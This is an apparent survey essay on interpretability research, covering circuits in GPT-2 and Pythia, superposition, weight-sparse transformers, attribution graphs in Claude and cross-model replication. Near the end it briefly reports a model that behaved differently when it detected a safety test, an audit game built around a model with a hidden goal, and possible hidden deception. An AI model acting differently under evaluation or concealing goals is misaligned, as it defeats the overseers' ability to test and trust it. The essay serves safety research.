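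The two accounts overlap. A neuron that favours answers ending in 2 follows a wave with a period of 10, and could count as a rule of thumb in one account and as part of a circle in the other. The accounts disagree mainly about whether a single method combines the components. If the models add angles accurately, the same formula should work for every pair of numbers, but if they rely on separate rules, they should make mistakes on sums that too few of the rules cover. Comparing the errors each account predicts with the models' actual errors would be a better test than looking for circles, because both accounts allow for periodic neurons.

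In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) asked whether a model adds long numbers the same way as short ones. They had Gemma-2-2B add pairs of numbers with one to eight digits each, covering all 64 combinations of lengths. Each prompt began with two solved examples. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and the model did better when the longer number came first.

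The researchers then patched each attention head to measure how much it contributed to the right answer. The important heads fell roughly into three groups, depending on whether the two numbers had equal lengths, one of them had a single digit, or neither was true. Sun and colleagues conclude that Gemma-2-2B switches between algorithms.

Their evidence doesn't establish that, because different heads could bring the digits together while later parts add them in the same way. The researchers patched only attention heads because they assumed that MLPs mainly retrieve facts. But MLPs help combine the angles in the modular addition network, and they do most of the computation when GPT-2 small chooses a later year. The study also didn't look for circles, so it can't show whether the model uses trigonometry or rules of thumb. It does raise the question of how length affects the circuit, which couldn't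 come up in the toy network because every number there was one token and all sums were the same length.

### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions. The network had to compress a list of features, x, into a shorter vector, h, and then reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

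ReLU sets negative values to zero. The researchers made some features more important than others and varied how often each feature was active. The network had two dimensions to store five features. When all five were usually active, it kept only the two most important. When they were rarely active, it stored all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

A calculation shows why this works only for rare features. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. Suppose each direction has a squared length of 1.447 and the bias b is −0.447. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are 0, the network reconstructs the list exactly:

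- The active feature gets 1.447 − 0.447 = 1.
- Each neighbour gets 1.447 · cos 72° − 0.447 = 0.
- The other two features get negative numbers, which ReLU turns into 0.

If two features that aren't neighbours are both active, each gets 1.447 + 1.447 · cos 144° − 0.447 = −0.171, so the network loses both. The inactive feature between them gets 0.447, so it wrongly appears active. Such errors are tolerable if they are rare enough.

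Language models have neurons that respond to several unrelated things, as the experiment would lead us to expect. The experiment also suggests why sparse autoencoders, which assume that only a few features are active at once, can recover readable features from models such as Pythia-70M.

The exact geometry is harder to test. In the toy model, the researchers chose the features, their importance and how often they occurred. Nobody has a list of the true features of English, so an arrangement observed in a pretrained model can't be checked against them in the same way. The amount of superposition may also differ between parts of a model. The compact neuron circuits in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* suggest that many neurons are more useful units of analysis than researchers expected from the superposition hypothesis.

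Superposition also affects weights. When features share directions, the model can have a large connection between two features that never occur together. The connection may look meaningful even though it is useless or slightly harmful, so it is risky to infer a circuit from a pretrained model's weights alone.

### A network that learns only the name task

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* trained tiny networks on a simplified version of IOI, the task of choosing between Mary and John. Each input had a start marker, three names and a marker where the network had to answer. After "John Mary John", the right answer was "Mary". There were six possible names and 60 possible inputs.

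A single head couldn't choose between the two names, but splitting the same number of weights between two heads in one layer gave perfect accuracy. The first head's output mostly supported both names, while the second mostly supported the right name and opposed the wrong one:

(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 · Mary

The measured outputs did not fit this formula exactly, but the wrong name roughly cancelled out. Position also mattered, since the network's accuracy was only about 70 per cent when the researchers trained it without position vectors.

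The paper reports that the second head attends to the name that isn't repeated, but the reported patterns are averages over many inputs. Unlike GPT-2 small's name movers, the head doesn't identify the unrepeated name in each input. Because the network has only one layer, the head's score for each of the first two names depends only on that name and its position. The third name can therefore change how much attention those two get in total, but not which of them gets more.

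The paper suggests that circuits in pretrained models may be overly complex because those models learn many tasks at once. But GPT-2 small's version of this task is also harder, because names can appear anywhere in a sentence, whereas the toy network always gets them in the same three positions. Every training batch contained all 60 inputs, so the toy network's perfect score doesn't show that it learned a rule it could apply to new names.

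A version of the toy model with two layers and one head per layer is closer to GPT-2 small. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries, which help determine where the head attends, lowered accuracy by about 100 per cent. Removing it from the values, which determine what the head copies, lowered accuracy by 93 per cent, and removing it from the keys lowered it by 27 per cent. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads also act on the name movers' queries. In both networks, therefore, an earlier head directs a later one, but the toy network has no equivalent of the full chain from previous token heads to name movers.

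### Training on code with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections in a model that performs more than one task to try to make it readable. They trained transformers with a design like GPT-2's on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

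A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, so the model is less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. To measure this, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that kept the error below a chosen level when every other part was replaced by its average activation (mean ablation). The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted code about equally well.

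The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine connections. At the opening quotation mark, its first MLP produces one signal that the token is a quotation mark and another for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it makes the matching mark more likely. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that these connections are enough to do the task and that deleting them makes the model fail.

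Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This suggests that lengthening a nested list could fool the model, because the extra tokens lower the average. In an invented example, a nested list with two open brackets among 16 tokens has the same average (0.125) as a shorter list with one among eight. Gao and colleagues found that the model did start to close nested lists wrongly when they made the lists longer.

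Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is useful evidence that a discovery in a sparse model can help us understand an ordinary one, because it led to a testable prediction. It doesn't prove that the dense models also average brackets, since they could fail for another reason.

The researchers examined only three tasks closely and chose them because their circuits looked simple. For a task that requires remembering whether a variable is a set or a string, they could describe the main steps but not every part. Some concepts were still spread over several nodes, especially in complex tasks.

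Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a given size, setting more of a model's weights to zero makes its predictions worse. Larger models can be both more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-2 small, by comparison, has 124 million weights. Their models are therefore a compromise between toy models and pretrained ones, and Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse training to produce a leading model.

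### When a small circuit is the wrong one

A small, readable circuit can still misrepresent the model. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and repeated much of the OpenAI study. The sparse models again had smaller circuits for choosing pronouns than a dense model did. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

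Drori then ran the search on a nonsense rule, in which the next word should be "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate, although nothing in training should have taught the model this rule. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar error. Removing selected parts of the model had apparently created a new behaviour instead of revealing an existing one.

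A simplified version of IOI shows how this can mislead. In prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should predict "him" because Leo is the other person. A simple circuit could output either the pronoun that matches the first person named or the opposite of the pronoun that matches the second. Both methods work if the two people have different genders, but only matching the first person works if they have the same gender.

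The whole model was right 89 per cent of the time when the names had different genders and 81 per cent when they had the same gender, so it couldn't have relied on the second name alone. Drori ran the search 100 times using only sentences with names of different genders, and 77 runs reached the target error. Many of these runs produced a circuit that was almost always wrong when the genders matched. A high score on the original sentences therefore didn't show that the search had found the model's method.

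Layer normalisation explains part of the problem. As in self-repair, it scales up whatever remains after the search removes other parts, so a few weak signals can become strong enough to produce the answer. Holding the scaling at its normal value made the circuits much larger. This improved the results for same-gender sentences in one model but worsened them in a smaller one.

Drori set removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which may give more faithful circuits. The results therefore count against the search method, but they aren't evidence that sparse training doesn't help. They also show why it matters to test a circuit on new kinds of sentences, even when every connection in it is easy to follow.

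### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual MLP weights without choosing a task in advance. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where this changed the model's predictions most, and asked a language model to describe what those places had in common. In a model trained on stories, zeroing one weight changed predictions most near words about speech, such as "called" and "shouted".

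They tested each description by restoring the weight only where the description applied. Let L be the model's loss when it is intact, L_zero the loss without the weight, and L_match the loss after this partial restoration. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_match − L) / (L_zero − L)

A second score, called inverse, uses the same formula but restores the weight only where the description doesn't apply. A good description has high recovery and low inverse:

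score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

In an invented example, removing the weight raises the loss from 3.000 to 3.010. Restoring it only in the described places lowers the loss to 3.001, which is a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else instead lowers the loss only to 3.008, which is an inverse of 0.2. These two values give a score of 0.8. The researchers required a score of at least 0.75 and rejected descriptions that applied to more than half of the text.

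Their results give the percentage of nonzero weights with a successful description. The last column counts only those that passed reliably across ten further samples of text:

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Reliable across ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
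| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The best comparison is between Drori's two models, because they have the same design and were trained on the same stories. The share of reliably described weights is more than six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. Pythia-70M differs in its training text as well as its density, so density alone may not explain its low figure. Its score also falls from 12 per cent to almost nothing, which shows how easily a description can fit a particular sample by accident.

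These figures support the idea that dense models use the same weights for many purposes. But a successful description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation. Even in the most readable model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no reliable short description.

### From sparse models back to GPT-2

If sparse models use the same mechanisms as dense ones, researchers could study the sparse models, which are easier to read, and apply what they learn to the dense ones. In an early attempt at this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps ("bridges") between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to translate that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment,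 on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from GPT-2 small itself. They approximate one of its weight matrices, W, as the product of two matrices that contain mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

If h is the vector entering the matrix, the output becomes a sum of separate contributions:

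hW ≈ sum over i of (h · column i of A) · (row i of B)

Each value of i corresponds to a unit that reads from a few numbers in h and writes to a few numbers in the output. Researchers can rank these units by their effect on a task and ablate them as they would neurons. An exact factorisation is possible, but its units generally connect to almost every input and output. Yan and colleagues instead accept a small error to get fewer connections.

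The researchers tested the method on IOI, the greater-than task, pronouns and Python documentation. When they replaced one MLP matrix, their circuits generally needed fewer connections than circuits of transcoder features to reach the same scores. They compared replacements only when the models' prediction losses were within 0.001 of each other. The method used less than 1 per cent of the text used to train the alternatives. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small was harder because small errors added up, and they had to adjust the remaining nonzero values with further training.

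This takes much less compute than training a sparse model from scratch, and it keeps the analysis close to a model that learned from ordinary text. But the circuit belongs to an approximation of GPT-2 small, and having few connections doesn't guarantee that a unit has a clear meaning. Drori's test with names of the same gender would be a useful check, because a faithful circuit should make the same predictions as GPT-2 small on sentences that the search didn't use.

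## How far do results on GPT-2 and Pythia reach today's models?

Methods developed on GPT-2 have worked on much larger models, which also contain some of the same kinds of attention head. Specific circuits carry over less well, since even models of similar size can use different heads for the same task. Some of the behaviours that worry people most in today's models never appear in GPT-2 or Pythia, so no circuit found there can explain them.

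### What has changed since GPT-2

The most obvious difference is size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, while DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, has 5,120. Patching each head in turn therefore takes about 36 times as many experiments on Chinchilla, and each experiment runs a model more than 500 times as large.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of the field, that many recent models also have a different design, with mixture-of-experts layers. In these layers, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. A layer can have from 8 to 256 or more of them. This makes patching harder to interpret, because changing an activation in one layer can change which experts the router picks in later layers. A researcher then can't easily separate the effect of the activation from the effect of the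 change in experts.

GPT-2 and Pythia only learned to predict text, but developers train current models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which can create new features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, that respond to harmful requests in general, mainly in conversations with a user. These draw on features for particular kinds of harm, which are active in ordinary text. The researchers infer that the further training combined concepts the model already had. A model like Pythia might contain the separate concepts, but researchers couldn't use it to study how a refusal combines them.

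Current models also often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and may run a search or a program as they do so. The circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia explain the choice of a single next word. In a long answer, a mistake could come from any of thousands of such choices, or from text that a search returned.

Some behaviours of today's models have no counterpart in GPT-2 and Pythia because those older models were not trained to behave as assistants. Barez and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that behaved differently when a prompt contained signs of a safety test.

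### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of circuit analysis on a larger model. It studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions by giving the letter A, B, C or D. The full model chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time, but a version with 7 billion weights did so only 26 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing. The smaller model reached 32 per cent when the researchers scored the text of each answer instead. It could therefore identify some of the right answers but could not match them to letters, so a study of small models alone would have had no circuit for this skill to find. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the skill appeared only in the larger model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because it is hard to learn.

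They began by measuring how much each head and MLP contributes directly to the logits of the four letters. To ignore parts that favour all four letters equally, they calculated

net effect = contribution to the right letter − average contribution to A, B, C and D

In Chinchilla, 45 of the 5,200 heads and MLPs accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the answer to the first question.

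The "correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and raise its score. They depend on earlier heads, because each letter comes before its answer and can't contain information about it. Head 24.18 attends from the end of the prompt to the text of the right answer, and the correct letter heads use its output to find the matching letter.

Lieberum and colleagues call heads like 24.18 "content gatherers", the same name Merullo and colleagues use for the heads in GPT-2 medium that help find an object's colour. In both models, one head brings information to the last position and a later head uses it to decide what to copy. This is good evidence that an arrangement seen in GPT-2 medium can also exist in a model about 200 times its size.

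The researchers had less success in working out what information the correct letter heads use. A head's attention depends on the product of a query q, from the end of the prompt, and a key k, from each letter. They split each into its average and its deviation from that average:

q · k = (q_avg + q_dev) · (k_avg + k_dev)

Only the product of the two deviations contained much information about which letter was right. Compressing the deviations to three dimensions did not make the heads less effective. In those dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D form the corners of a tetrahedron.

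One explanation is that the dimensions represent a position in a list, such as "second item". To test this, Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters. The compressed signals then recovered only a third to a half of the effect on the model's prediction error. Changing the punctuation between the answers made little difference, so the signal doesn't depend on one exact layout. But part of it seems specific to the letters A to D. When the answers were numbered 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly at the task and the heads hardly contributed.

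The study covered only six subjects in which Chinchilla did well, and it did not examine how the model determines the correct answer or what individual neurons do. As with GPT-2, patching located the important parts of the model, which has 70 billion weights, but the study could not fully explain what those parts compute.

### Planning a rhyme in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a single prompt. They made each graph in four steps:

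1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs.
2. They ran a prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLPs. They kept the attention patterns from the original model and added error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder got wrong.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, removed the weak links and grouped similar features by hand.
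4. They suppressed or added groups of features in Claude itself, to check whether its answers changed as the graph predicted.

The fourth step is essential because the graph describes the transcoder's calculation, which may differ from Claude's.

In one test, Claude completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Changing the features at other positions had no effect.

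They then took 25 other poems and added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. Claude ended the next line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

A circuit study of the next word alone could easily miss this kind of planning. Model size may also matter. When Lindsey and colleagues compared translations of the same paragraphs, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially for pairs such as English and Chinese that don't share an alphabet. Results from a small model could therefore lead researchers to underestimate how much languages have in common inside a larger one.

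Addition is one case where earlier results carry over to today's models. When Claude added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. This fits the account of arithmetic as a collection of rules of thumb. But when asked how it had reached 95, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture a small fraction of what the model does. They don't know how typical such examples are.

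The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they don't show why a head attends to one word and not another, something researchers can explain in GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues ran into this limit when Claude had to give the opposite of "small" in French, because a crucial step worked by changing where heads attend. For the sentence about Mary and John, a graph of this kind would include the name movers' attention to "Mary" without explaining it. Most of what Wang and colleagues discovered in GPT-2 small is about how the name movers come to attend to "Mary".

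### Three models, the same tasks

Obstacles other than size also limit how far these results reach. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared Pythia-1B with OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. Xu looked for heads whose attention patterns matched those in known circuits, then used mean ablation to test whether the matching heads mattered.

Different attention heads mattered in each model on the task of choosing "Mary" over "John". The results below show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing each kind of head. An answer is correct only if the right name outscores every other word.

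| Heads removed | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Attend to "Mary", like name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attend to "John", like S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The large drop in Pythia-1B doesn't seem to come from general damage to the model, since removing the same previous token heads had no effect on its ability to choose a later year. OLMoE's result in the same row is harder to interpret. It nearly always ranks the right name above the wrong one, but it often ranks some other word above both, so the removal may have raised accuracy just by making those other words less likely.

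As a control, Xu also removed random sets of heads from the same layers. In OLMoE, removing random heads lowered performance by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 18 for removing the heads that attend to "Mary". The difference was much smaller in OLMo 1B, where performance fell by 9.6 points for random heads and 17 for the chosen ones.

Xu concludes that Pythia-1B's name-mover-like heads accompany the right answer without causing it. Alternatively, other heads may make up for their loss, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Removing only the heads that attend to "John" lowers the model's accuracy to about 57 per cent. Also removing the heads that attend to "Mary" lowers it to 37.6 per cent and makes the model slightly prefer the wrong name on average, so these heads seem to contribute when the others are missing.

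The clearest evidence that an attention pattern can mislead comes from a task where the model has to remember who lives where, such as completing "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". Xu chose the five heads in Pythia-1B that seemed to fit the task best because they attended to the right city. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49 to 86.4 per cent, and removing any one of them raised it by 13 to 23 percentage points.

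Four of the five heads were mainly attention sinks. When Xu excluded all such heads and selected a new set, removing that set lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, as removing a useful circuit should. But the same rule failed in OLMo 1B, where some attention sinks did contribute to the task. Removing the heads selected without them made almost no difference. No simple filter worked in both models, so Xu recommends removing each head separately to see whether it helps or harms performance.

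Accuracy alone can also hide the effect of removing heads. On the task of choosing a later year, removing five selected heads from OLMo 1B lowered accuracy by less than 1 point but shrank the average gap between the logits of right and wrong years by 1.98. The same procedure in Pythia-1B lowered accuracy by 69 points.

Xu's study used only one trained copy of each model, so some of the differences between models could come from their random initial weights. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57 per cent of the time, but does not explain why Wang and colleagues measured 99.3 per cent on very similar sentences. Xu's comparison between the three larger models doesn't depend on the GPT-2 small figure, but an independent replication would make the comparison more convincing.

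Other comparisons have found more in common. Pythia models of different sizes have similar kinds of head, and in both Pythia-1B and Gemma 2B a single head carries the subject's number (singular or plural). In a companion study of the same three models, Xu found no attention sinks in the first two layers at any checkpoint, and earlier researchers had seen the same pattern in Llama-2-7B. Findings about kinds of head and where they can form may therefore apply to more models than a list of the heads that one model needs for one task.

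### Where should the effort go?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing detailed explanations, which have mostly come from small models, or to concentrate on practical safety problems in current models. Barez and colleagues call these the "ambitious" and "pragmatic" approaches. They list four other approaches, but this disagreement is the most relevant to the value of GPT-2 and Pythia.

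Leo Gao argued for ambitious interpretability in 2025 on the grounds that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures. If researchers have explained 30 per cent of a model's computation and found no sign of deception, deception could still be in the other 70 per cent. Gao proposes starting with loose tests of explanations and making the tests stricter as methods improve.

Small open models are well suited to checking explanations, because anyone can repeat an experiment on them and finding a mistake takes little effort. Mistakes are likely even when the network is simple. After researchers had proposed two explanations of how toy networks combine shuffles, a third group argued in 2025 that both were incomplete and offered a broader one. If it takes three attempts to explain a network trained on one mathematical rule, a first explanation of a current model deserves very little confidence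 unless other researchers can check it. The researchers who studied Claude also started with a smaller model, developing attribution graphs on an 18-layer one before applying them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to the companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread.

Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind made the pragmatic case, also in 2025. Nanda co-wrote several of the best-known circuit studies, including those of modular addition, copy suppression and Chinchilla. According to Barez and colleagues, Nanda's group argues that researchers can make a model safer without fully explaining it. The group says researchers should choose tasks on current models that resemble the problems they expect in future ones, and use whichever method works best, even if that means not looking inside the model.

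Researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. This let them compare the teams' methods on a problem that matters for safety. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers found and suppressed a direction in the activations related to being tested. They could then see how the model behaved when it was less able to recognise a test, without knowing the full circuit behind that ability.

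Simple methods are also strong baselines. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that changing the prompt often controls a model better than changing its activations. In another study, automated auditors did not clearly do better with tools for reading a model's activations than they did by questioning the model. A circuit that passes every test of faithfulness may still have no practical use if a well-written prompt achieves the same result.

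But a direction that controls a model's behaviour on one set of prompts may stop working on others without warning. The pragmatic approach also offers no way to show that a model has no hidden problem, and attribution graphs can't yet do that either. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only slight evidence that the model was safe.

The computing power required is another obstacle to detailed work on the largest models. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU hours, and they consider the method intractable for the leading models. Anthropic did train one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial product, so the limit depends partly on who does the research. University researchers may lack both the computing power and access to the weights.

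Barez and colleagues describe the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as "largely untested", and recommend dividing resources between interpretability and other safety work. That seems right on the present evidence. The pragmatic argument is a strong objection to treating another circuit in GPT-2 as progress on safety in itself, but a much weaker objection to using GPT-2 to test whether a method works before relying on it elsewhere.

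### What GPT-2 and Pythia are still good for

The pragmatic objection matters least when researchers use these models to test new methods. Developers can compare a method's results with the published circuits in GPT-2 small, as Goodfire did with its transcoder, but they still need to retest the method on a larger model, especially one with mixture-of-experts layers.

Pythia also remains useful for studying how circuits form, because its training checkpoints are public. Researchers who want to predict or prevent unwanted behaviour during training need checkpoints, and Barez and colleagues note in their survey that these are still difficult to obtain for most models. (Stella Biderman, who led the work on Pythia, was one of the survey's senior advisers.) Researchers can check what they find in Pythia against OLMo and OLMoE.

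GPT-2 and Pythia were trained only to predict text, which is an advantage for questions about language. If Pythia makes verbs agree with their subjects, it learned to do so from that training, not from instructions or human ratings.

Researchers can also use results from GPT-2 and Pythia to decide what to look for in newer models. Xu tested OLMo for the kinds of head that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues' discovery of backup heads also led Lieberum and colleagues to suspect similar behaviour in Chinchilla when their patching results were inconsistent. Researchers still have to repeat the causal tests in each new model, because a head with a familiar attention pattern may not do the familiar job, and a circuit's size in GPT-2 may not indicate its size in a current model.

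Results on GPT-2 and Pythia don't support claims about the safety of current models. An explanation of how Pythia chooses a verb gives no reason to trust an assistant that can run programs or recognise a safety test. To study those behaviours, researchers need access to models that have them, and for the most capable commercial models, they usually have to work for the developer or get its permission.
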